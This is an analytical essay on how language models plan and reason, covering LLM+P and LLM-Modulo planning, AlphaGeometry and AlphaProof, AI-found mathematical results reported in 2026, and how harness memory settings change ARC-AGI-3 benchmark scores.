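*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) automates more of the LLM+P process. The language model writes both the domain file and the problem file, and further calls to the model fix errors that a validator reports. The table shows average scores on four PlanBench tasks, including Mystery Blocksworld, and the share of each model's errors that disappeared when it used the planner.

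| Model | Alone | With the planner | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.6% | 91.6% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8% | 97.5% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7% | 89.7% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.6% | 97.8% | 6% |

The newer of the two Gemini models seems to have internalised what the planner provides. The planner added 15 points to the older model's score and almost nothing to the newer one's. A ceiling effect alone doesn't explain this, since the planner also removed a far smaller share of the newer model's errors. Some of those errors may not be planning errors, though, because GPT-5-mini marked the answers and may have marked some incorrectly.

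GPT-5.4's low score without a planner is odd because the smaller and older GPT-5-mini did much better. GPT-5.4 may have done little step-by-step reasoning under this experiment's settings. If so, its gain shows how much a planner helps a model that reasons little before answering, not what GPT-5.4 can do at its best.

On the trip-planning task, Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% both with and without the planner. The best system in Gundawar and colleagues' 2024 experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics, had scored 47%. For small problems with clearly stated rules, a good model no longer seems to need the outside planner to find an answer. The planner still helps on harder problems, as the 34 extra solutions in the larger test show.

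### Where the guarantee comes from

A language model alone cannot guarantee that its plan is valid. In LLM+P the planner provides that guarantee, and in LLM-Modulo the critics do. Both guarantees apply only to the world described in the domain file. If that file omits the rule that the hand must be empty before it picks up a block, VAL will accept a plan in which the hand picks up B while still holding C.

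It therefore matters who writes the file. Liu and colleagues relied on an expert. In LLM-Modulo, an expert works out the rules with the model's help and approves them once per domain. In La Malfa and colleagues' system, no person checks the files, so the planner guarantees only that the plan fits the model's interpretation of the request. That interpretation was nearly always right on PlanBench, where the prompt states every rule, but a household robot's owner would rarely state them all. Corrêa and colleagues also gave the models complete rules, so they didn't test how the models plan when they have to discover the rules, as in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

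A checker also can't show that a goal is impossible, because it only judges the plans it is given. A complete planner can, at least in principle, by searching every reachable state and finding no plan. When Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati gave o1-preview 100 impossible Blocksworld goals, it identified 27 as impossible and wrote full, invalid plans for 54. An LLM-Modulo loop would reject all 54 plans, but the user still wouldn't know whether a valid plan existed.

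Running VAL on a model's plan takes almost no effort if you have a reliable domain file. Corrêa and colleagues used it to grade their results. Because the check is so easy, it is worth keeping even if the model becomes a better planner than any planning program.

### Kambhampati's position

Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models generate candidate plans but do not plan. In their view, a model retrieves an approximate plan from its training data without checking whether the steps fit together. People can mistake this for planning because a general outline, such as advice on organising a wedding, sounds fine when nobody has to follow it exactly.

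They had three main arguments. A model takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is, whereas a program that searches for an answer usually takes longer on harder questions. Models failed when the names in a problem changed, even though the problem stayed the same. And models were poor at checking plans, so asking them to criticise their own work didn't help. In an experiment on colouring graphs, self-criticism made GPT-4's results worse because it rejected correct answers. The LLM-Modulo results also fitted this account. The loop that reached 82% on Blocksworld reached only about 10% on the Mystery version, since a checker can't help much if the model never suggests a plausible plan.

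The argument from renaming no longer holds for the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 problems with random names, without tools or an outside critic, and most of those plans can't have come from recognising a familiar puzzle. The argument about time is weaker too, because a reasoning model can write more tokens when a problem is harder. Gemini used many more on the renamed problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in QwQ-32B, an open model that typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a Mystery problem. The paper links these long texts to the model's adaptation to the new meanings of the names.

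When Kambhampati's group tested o1, it changed its description, calling the model an "approximate reasoner" rather than a system for approximate retrieval. A later paper from the group, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), points to the answer-checking programs used in RL. On this account, the outside checker is now used during training instead of when the model is run. This explains how a model could learn to plan without a critic present, but it doesn't show that the model isn't planning, because a skill learned with a checker can still be used without one.

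That paper's title makes a separate claim, that the text a model writes before its answer should not be taken as a record of thinking. Valid plans are strong evidence, but not proof, that a model works out the consequences of actions in advance. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, find no clear evidence that models keep track of the state. In a version updated in October 2026, 58% of the invalid plans broke a rule at the first action. However, Blocksworld scores for the newest models ranged from nearly perfect with PDDL prompts to zero with some plain-language prompts, which suggests that the format of the prompts or answers decided some of the scores. It is also hard to see how a model could write hundreds of valid steps in an unfamiliar domain without tracking the state somehow.

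A more specific weakness may lie in seeing what is possible several steps ahead. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave open models with up to 27 billion weights 1,040 questions about planning problems. The pattern of right and wrong answers fitted two separate abilities better than one. The first is judging whether an action is allowed and what it changes. The second is judging which states are reachable and which facts every plan must pass through, such as clear(A) in the three-block problem. In their statistical model, the chance of a correct answer is a product:

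p = p₁ × p₂

If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.2, the model answers correctly 18% of the time, and perfecting the first ability raises this only to 20%. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly changed the second. A harness with files for recording visited states and dead ends did not raise overall accuracy for seven of the eight models that could use it. All these models are much smaller than the ones that rival classical planners, so those larger models may not have the same weakness.

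Frontier models still have trouble with less familiar kinds of planning. In *MindTopo* (2026), a set of puzzles about knots, enclosures and other topological relations, GPT-6 Astra had the highest planning score of any model, at 50%. It scored 82% on the easiest planning puzzles, while people scored almost 100%. But it also scored only 76% on the easy questions that involved no planning, compared with 94% for people, so much of the difficulty probably comes from understanding the shapes rather than choosing a sequence of moves.

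## Mathematical proof: from a language model with a symbolic engine to general models

A mathematical proof is like a plan in that fixed rules determine which steps are allowed and a program can check each one. But the planners in the last section chose from a finite list of actions. A proof may need something that isn't in the problem, such as an extra point in a diagram, and there are infinitely many points to choose from.

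*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a system in which a symbolic engine makes the deductions and a small language model suggests what to add to the diagram. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested it on geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students.

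### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

The engine starts with the facts in the problem and applies a fixed list of geometric rules. One rule might be that two triangles with three pairs of equal sides also have equal angles. The engine adds each result to its facts and repeats until nothing new follows. A second component does algebra with angles, ratios and distances. For example, if a, b, c and d are the positions of four points on a line, it can deduce b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, because b and d are both halfway between a and c.

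Suppose the problem is to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C.

1. The engine derives everything it can from AB = AC and doesn't reach the goal.
2. The language model reads the problem as text and writes one construction: let D be the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine runs again with the new point. BD equals DC, AB equals AC, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD, so their angles at B and C are equal. Since B, D and C lie on one line, these are also the angles of the original triangle.

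Harder problems need more rounds, and one from the 2015 IMO needed three added points. The engine makes every deduction, so a poor suggestion should waste time but not make the proof wrong.

Few geometry proofs exist in a form a computer can read, so the researchers made their own training data. They generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, ran the engine on them, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. Sometimes a proof relied on a point that the theorem didn't mention, like D above, and the language model learned to supply such points. This produced 100 million different theorems, about 9 million of which needed an added point. The model has only 151 million weights and was trained without any human proofs.

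### What each part added

The researchers tested ten methods on 30 IMO problems from 2000 onward. The table shows the results that separate the parts of the system.

| System | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| Full engine (rules and algebra) | 14 |
| Full engine with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
| Full engine with hand-written heuristics | 18 |
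| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The interaction effect between GPT-4 and the engine is one problem. AlphaGeometry's own language model only suggests constructions, so it would solve no problems without the engine, and its interaction effect with the engine is 11 problems. Part of this gain depended on the model learning how the engine works. When the researchers trained it only on the 9 million proofs with added points, leaving out those the engine could complete alone, the system solved 21 problems. The fully trained system also solved 21 with less than 2% of its normal search.

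Later work on the same 30 problems makes this much weaker evidence for combining a language model with a symbolic engine than it first appears.

### Results without a language model

Wu's method, which the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, turns a diagram into coordinates and polynomial equations. In the triangle above, put B at (−1, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (x, y). Then AB = AC means

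(x + 1)² + y² = (x − 1)² + y²

This simplifies to 4x = 0. The two sides therefore have slopes y and −y, so they make equal angles with BC, and the proof requires no extra point.

Trinh and colleagues had credited Wu's method with solving 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) reran it in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* and solved 15, all but one within five seconds on a laptop. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine, without the language model, together solved 21. The average silver medallist would solve about 23 and the average gold medallist about 26. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that the full AlphaGeometry system had missed, bringing their combined total to 27. Each combination stops when either method succeeds, so the gain comes from the methods solving different problems.

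In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) then replaced the language model with random choice. They also built HAGeo, which contains no neural network. It measures a numerical drawing of the problem and favors points with a special property, such as a midpoint that happens to lie on an existing circle. The table includes results on 409 further problems that are harder on average.

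| System | 30 IMO problems | 409 further problems |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues' engine alone | 15 | not reported |
| AlphaGeometry | 24 | 43.3% |
| Engine with random points | 25 | 49.9% |
| HAGeo | 28 | 64.3% |

AlphaGeometry's count here is 24 because Duan and colleagues found an error in one of its 25 published proofs. The proof assumed without justification that three points lay on a line, so the engine's proofs are guaranteed to be correct only if its code is correct.

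Adding random points raised the engine's score by ten problems, the same gain that AlphaGeometry's language model gave its own engine once the faulty proof is excluded. The original ablation made the model seem more necessary than it was because it compared the model with weak hand-written heuristics. On this evidence, AlphaGeometry's results came mostly from the engine, helped by a very large number of attempts at adding points.

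The comparison is not perfectly controlled. Duan and colleagues' engine ran about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and could handle some deductions that the older one couldn't. They also gave AlphaGeometry a smaller search on the 409 problems than in its original tests, to fit the time limit on their machine. Running AlphaGeometry's language model with the newer engine would show whether the model's suggestions are any better than random ones.

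The 30 problems also leave out the quarter or so of IMO geometry problems that AlphaGeometry's formal language couldn't express. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that the first AlphaGeometry solved 54% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 and its successor 84%. But the successor had a richer formal language, a faster engine and several language models, so this improvement doesn't show how much the language models contributed.

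### AlphaProof and Lean

In algebra and number theory, no engine can derive everything of interest in a few minutes. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system. AlphaProof instead uses Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a small trusted program can check.

A Lean proof consists of commands called tactics. After each one, Lean shows the facts established so far and the goals that remain. Suppose the goal is to show that some prime is larger than n. A useful tactic introduces p, the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The remaining goal is to show that p is larger than n. If it weren't, p would divide both n! and n! + 1, and therefore also their difference, 1, which is impossible. Introducing p is the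 same kind of step as adding the midpoint D.

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion weights. It reads the current proof state in Lean, suggests several tactics, and estimates how much of the proof remains. A tree search tries the tactics in Lean and uses the estimates to decide which branches to explore further. When a tactic splits a goal into several, the search has to prove all of them.

AlphaProof's network first learned from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps in human Lean proofs. The main stage was reinforcement learning, which subtracted one point for each tactic, so shorter proofs earned a higher reward. For this stage, a version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Even if many translations were inaccurate, they were still useful for training because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove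 the resulting statements. AlphaProof therefore used Lean in both training and search.

RL also reduced how much search AlphaProof needed. The final version solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 search steps each, a rate that earlier versions couldn't reach even with far more steps. Training had partly internalised the search, in that the network could now do some of what had previously required search steps.

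For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on them before returning to the original. This raised its score by 15 percentage points over a long search alone on past IMO problems and on problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest. AlphaProof is one of the few systems in these cases whose weights change in response to the task it is given, although the process could take hundreds of days of computing on one of Google's AI chips for each problem.

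At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they earned a silver-medal score, one point below gold. The computation took days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

### Olympiad proofs in ordinary language

A year later, two general language models reached gold-medal level without a symbolic engine or Lean. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model as working in ordinary language from start to finish. Each earned full marks on five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO.

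The problems differed from those of 2024, so this was not a controlled comparison between a model and a composite system, but it showed that a general model could do without the components that had seemed essential a year earlier. The model also did not need each problem translated into a formal language, a step that had prevented AlphaGeometry from handling a quarter of IMO geometry problems.

The models' proofs could no longer be checked automatically, so human graders had to read them. Hubert and colleagues describe reliably verifying such informal reasoning as an unsolved research problem.

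### Research results in 2026

General models soon moved from contest questions to open research problems. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials that had been open since 1939. Others had verified the result by the next morning.

In August, Anthropic described an attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. An employee who isn't a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to try it. Claude generated and tested 650 ideas, all of which failed. He told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed each other's work. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the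 line, up from the previous record of 41.6%.

The result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, came in September. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a team of about 10,000 agents found a flow that does. The flow starts at rest, and a smooth outside force drives it into a narrowing, ever faster vortex while its total energy stays finite.

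OpenAI gave the agents a cached copy of the internet and the ability to run code. It divided them into groups and asked some to prove that such a breakdown is impossible and others to find one. A group of nearly 100 agents first settled a related problem for the Euler equations, which ignore a fluid's internal friction. That problem involved no outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and switched them to a better-trained version of the model when it became available. The staff also used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The agents produced the proof 88 hours after the first of them started.

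Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars. The controversy concerns Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Their work on related equations prompted rumors that led OpenAI to begin its own work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work. It can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

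In December, Anthropic published a five-page answer to the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while preserving addition and scaling. A rotation of three-dimensional space, for example, leaves its axis in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace. The problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the setting of quantum mechanics, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. An internal Claude model built an operator with no such subspace.

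According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), Claude read a construction on 5 November from an OpenAI result on a weaker version of the invariant subspace problem. That construction kept the operator's building blocks separate, while Claude linked copies of the same block through small disturbances. Claude had the proof by 14 November. Being able to read recent work probably helped, since Claude acknowledges a debt to OpenAI's construction in its paper.

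### When Lean came in

Lean certified the Navier–Stokes proof but had no reported part in finding it. After the agents had finished, the formal version took another 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model than the one that found the proof. In Anthropic's account of the result on zeros, the Lean version also came only after Claude had found and checked the argument. According to the closing note of the paper on the invariant subspace problem, the Claude model made the discovery, and Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument. The summary of that note in Matemáticas y sus fronteras gives Lean no role in the discovery, though it doesn't date the formal version.

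Lean was much more central when Anthropic used a team of agents to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, and the agents turned the known argument into a form Lean could check. A planning tool called Prove2Me divided the argument into smaller theorems and kept a plain-language description of each, so that agents could find and reuse them. The work took just under two weeks.

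A Lean check establishes that the formal statement is true, but someone still has to check that it matches the theorem in the paper. *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI in October did not state the theorem that their papers claimed. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) confirmed that the formal statement is the right one and reran the proof through three separate checkers.

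People can follow a five-page argument. According to Novaknown, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude produced in November 2026 is 17.4 million lines of Lean, and no person has read it. Mathematicians' confidence in it therefore rests on proof-checking software.

### What the agent teams added

None of these accounts compares a team of agents with a single agent given the same amount of computing. They also differ enormously in scale, as the table shows.

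| Result | Agents | Output tokens | Lean's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros on the line | about 60 | 31 million | after the discovery |
| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | about 130 billion | after the discovery |
| Formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | a team of unstated size | about 6 billion | part of the task |

A large team might help only because it makes many attempts. If each agent had a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding the proof, 10,000 independent agents would have a 99% chance of finding it at least once. This is the pass@k effect from the RL experiments, with k = 10,000.

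Some details suggest that the Navier–Stokes agents did more than this. The successful group had received ideas collected from other groups, and all the agents that were moved from other problems could build on the Euler solution. But OpenAI's staff made several of the important decisions, including which problem to concentrate on and when to share ideas, and Quanta Magazine describes the agents as working under the direction of the company's mathematicians. The switch to a better model partway through makes it even harder to isolate the team's contribution.

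The work on zeros comes closer to a before-and-after comparison, because Claude's first 650 ideas failed and its later attempt with 60 copies succeeded. But the second attempt also went much deeper, and Claude had by then received encouragement to keep going, which Anthropic thinks helped it overcome its initial doubts. A proper ablation would give the same number of tokens to one agent, to many agents that can't communicate, and to many that can. The difference between the last two would measure how much cooperation helps.

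### From system to model

In July 2025, the month of the gold-level IMO results, Schiestle and Imbrie published a brief on systems turning into models for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It describes four routes to progress. A new model can lead to a better model or to a new system built around it, and a system's weaknesses can lead to a better system. The fourth route, from system to model, is internalisation.

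The history of machine proof broadly fits this account. AlphaGeometry was built around a language model and a symbolic engine, AlphaGeometry 2 improved on it, and in 2025 general models worked without a symbolic engine. AlphaProof shows one way this can happen, since reinforcement learning trained its network to do some of the work of search.

It is less clear that the general models drew on AlphaGeometry or AlphaProof. OpenAI, which had built neither system, reached the same level in the same month. Step-by-step reasoning is a more likely common source, and Schiestle and Imbrie also count it as a system-to-model innovation. Their account may therefore be right about the pattern even if the geometry engine contributed little to the later models.

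Once general models could write proofs, the laboratories built larger systems around them, with thousands of agents and tools for dividing up the work. The brief allows for this, because it describes models and systems as improving each other in turn. Lean's guarantee may never move into a model, because its value comes from being independent of whatever wrote the proof. A model that checks its own work can repeat its mistakes.

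General models work across a much wider range of mathematics. To use AlphaGeometry's method in another branch of mathematics, engineers would need a formal description of its objects, a generator of random problems, a symbolic engine and a way to trace each conclusion back to its premises. A general model needs none of these to move from olympiad problems to fluid equations. The specialised approach still takes far less computation where it applies. HAGeo solved the geometry problems from the 2024 and 2025 IMOs in under 20 seconds each, on ordinary processors.

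## ARC-AGI-3 games: how memory and the surrounding program change a model's score

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The best model at release scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, but only in a harness (the program surrounding the model) that kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next. In a harness that kept only the model's own notes, it never scored above 62.7%.

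### Games without instructions

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click a cell. The player gets no explanation of what these actions do or how to win. In an invented example, the first key slides a blue square until it hits a wall, and clicking a grey bar opens a gap in the wall. The player then has to guess that the square belongs inside a yellow outline on the far side.

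Nothing in the games moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and relied on basic ideas such as objects, gravity and the difference between inside and outside. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows how the game responds, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

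Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two people finished on their first attempt. The benchmark has 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55, one for testing companies' models and one for a yearly competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanics, so a high score on the public games is weak evidence that a model can play unfamiliar ones. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

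### Counting moves

The foundation calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). It ranks the human testers who completed a level by the number of actions they took, and uses the middle one's count, h, as the baseline. If an agent completes the level in a actions, its score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Suppose h, the human action count, is 20. An agent that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)², or 64%, and one that takes 40 scores 25%. The foundation stops an agent at five times the human count, here 100 actions, when it could earn only 4%. The limit of 1.15 prevents a two-move exploit from producing a huge score.

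Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. An agent that completes the first three levels at 64% each and then gets stuck scores 0.64 × (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 25.6%, for the game. RHAE is the average game score.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can reason or run code for any length of time without lowering its score. The squaring also magnifies differences between agents. Below the limit, an agent scores twice as high as another if it completes the same levels with 29% fewer actions.

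### What the official harness threw away

Soon after the benchmark's release, the foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It traced their scores of under 1% to three systematic errors, which The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes as failures of the models. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that GPT-5.6 Sol also dwelt on each move and made little progress, but it attributed much of this to the harness.

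Reasoning models do most of their thinking in private text before they write a reply. The official harness carried the reply to the next turn but deleted the private text after every move. Suppose Sol worked out on move 12 that a key rotates a piece only when the piece is away from the wall. Unless Sol also put that rule in its reply, it had to work the rule out again on move 13.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold only about 42 grids. People take about 50 moves to finish one level of a public game, so a model that took as many would lose the first grids before finishing the level.

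OpenAI changed both settings to the ones it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning text in the conversation. When a conversation grows too long, compaction replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from there. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates from the official records of human play that the average tester scored 48%.

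Because of the squaring, completing the same levels with about 41% fewer actions could produce a rise this large. But Sol also got further. With the new settings, it completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had completed more than the first.

Replays can show which mistakes a model makes, but not whether it would have made them if it still had access to its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's comparison can show this because it kept the model and the games the same. However, it does not separate the effects of the two settings, and OpenAI ran it on its own model and on the public games.

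### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September, the foundation ran its own similar comparison on hidden games. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface and carries forward the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

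| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

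Going from medium to maximum effort added 24.1 points in the Standard harness and 0.2 in the Provider Adapter. The interaction effect between effort and harness is therefore

I = 98.6 − 62.7 − 98.4 + 38.6 = −23.9 points

The 100% ceiling on scores could account for nearly all of this negative interaction. At medium effort with the adapter, Astra was only 1.6 points short of 100%, so even a perfect score at maximum effort would have given an interaction of −22.5. Memory and extra reasoning may also substitute for each other, since a model that remembers its conclusions doesn't need to work them out again.

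Log-odds don't show how effort and memory interact this time. The interaction is −0.8 when medium effort is compared with maximum, but +2.1 when it is compared with high. The sign depends on whether Astra scored 98.6% or 99.9%, a gap smaller than the 1.8 points that one of the 55 games is worth. Only harder games could show the interaction.

With reasoning effort set to none (the top row of the table), the adapter still raised Astra's score by 61.5 points. Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to retain at that setting, so most of the gain probably came from keeping a usable history of the game. Astra also scored higher in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort, possibly because a model with no private text has to reason in its reply, which the harness preserves.

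On the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster with the adapter.

At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. It now thinks that a frontier model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once the model understands how a game works. Astra cost about $315 a game, far more than the human testers, whom the foundation paid roughly $13 for each game they tried plus $5 for each one they completed.

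### Newer models and the same memory

The results so far suggest that newer models aren't internalising this kind of memory, because if they were, the adapter should help them less. OpenAI's two settings added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score, and the adapter added 36 to Astra's at maximum effort. These gains were 29% of the points Sol was missing and 96% of the points Astra was missing. The comparison is rough because Sol played the public games and Astra the hidden ones, but it fits the prediction by Goemans and colleagues that some additions help more as the underlying model gets stronger. Stronger models may gain more from memory because they produce more that is worth remembering.

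Newer models also manage better without the adapter. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games in July and Astra 62.7% in September. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores that the foundation published in December:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

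The two models with both scores differ by only 2.5 points with the adapter but by more than 20 without it. The Standard harness therefore still separates the best models, though it may largely be measuring how well they write notes for themselves. Astra's notes were unusually dense. It invented a shorthand for each game, in which one line might record a planned series of changes to two mechanisms or the coordinates of every control.

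### Perfect scores on the public games

Other teams have built more elaborate harnesses. NVIDIA first used its agent, AVO (Agentic Variation Operators), to speed up programs for graphics chips. In one seven-day run, AVO explored more than 500 ideas and produced code up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's own library. AVO has a lasting memory of earlier attempts and their results and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it stops making progress.

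NVIDIA then connected the same agent to the ARC-AGI-3 games, with Claude Opus 5 as the model. AVO completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games in 6,624 actions and scored 100%. The model received each grid as text, so it played without vision.

In its announcement, NVIDIA says AVO lifted Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, but later warns against attributing the difference to AVO. The 30% comes from the foundation's own test, which used a different reasoning setting and a very different setup. VISTA, an earlier harness for these games whose interface design NVIDIA partly followed, needed 7,542 actions for the same levels, also with Opus 5. NVIDIA says the comparison with AVO is not a controlled ablation because the two systems differ in memory, input format and much else.

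VISTA ran Opus 5 inside Claude Code, an ordinary programming agent, and also completed every level. AVO's memory and supervisor were therefore not necessary for finishing the games, though they may account for some of the 12% saving in actions. Near-perfect public scores are no longer rare. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports similar results for Schema. Schema and another harness, Tycho, both have the model write each game's rules as a program.

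NVIDIA considers the agent's transfer from chip programming to games more important than its score. The same agent did work in two very different fields, but engineers gave it a new interface for the games, borrowing ideas from people who had already studied them.

### Lean harnesses in the competition

The yearly competition uses hidden games, and entrants must run their systems offline on limited hardware, which rules out the large commercial models. The first interim prize, for entries submitted by the end of June, went to the Duck, a harness from Tufa Labs. It ran Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion weights, and let the model play by writing and running Python. The model could view the grid as an image or text, or zoom in on a region.

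Tufa Labs found that hand-built tools hurt the model's performance, and that it did better when it could improvise. According to ARC Prize, the group attributes its gains to images and better base models. Similarly, the third-placed entry had a system for generating several candidate moves and choosing among them, but its highest-scoring run had that system switched off entirely.

The Duck also deleted its oldest messages to make room for new ones, the practice OpenAI blamed for Sol's poor results. The Duck's win in June only weakly contradicts that explanation. Its model worked in a running Python session, so anything it saved there as a variable could outlast the deleted messages, and it only had to outscore other small models to win.

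Images seem to have helped the Duck, but AVO reached 100% without them, perhaps because a stronger model is better at reading shapes from a grid of characters. No experiment has tested the two models with and without images in the same harness.

The foundation announced the final results on December 4. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with a score of 72.56%, but no one won the $700,000 grand prize. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place for a research paper. Their system keeps a complete record of what the model has seen and done and lets the model search it with code.

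*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Tufa Labs won the final ranking, which was separate. Frieder's system ran a compressed version of a 176-billion-weight open model on a single graphics card for nine hours. The agents tested guesses about a game with short bursts of moves. They recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which remained available when the model's input filled up and had to start afresh. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games, so everything an agent learned about a game was in its input or its files.

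Frieder concludes that no single component explains his results and that they came from many choices about design, training and running the model. OpenAI, by contrast, tripled a score by changing two settings. Frieder's agents ran in Codex's harness, which already manages long histories. They may therefore have started with the easiest large gain, which could explain the difference. A claim like Frieder's is hard to test, since a system with ten optional features has 1,024 possible versions.

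### Is the score the model's or the system's?

The 99.9% result revived the argument about what such tests measure. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that many reports, including one from her own publication, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra used the adapter and Sol used the Standard harness. Her correction is right, but her title understates the model's contribution. Within the Standard harness, changing the model raised the score by 55 points, while the adapter added at most 37 points to the best Standard score.

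François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, objects to preparing a system for this particular test, but not to a product's general features. *ARC-AGI-3* describes two kinds of preparation. One is tuning a system on the public games and then reporting its score on those games. The other is building a system for this type of game in general, by training it on thousands of imitations or writing strategies into the harness.

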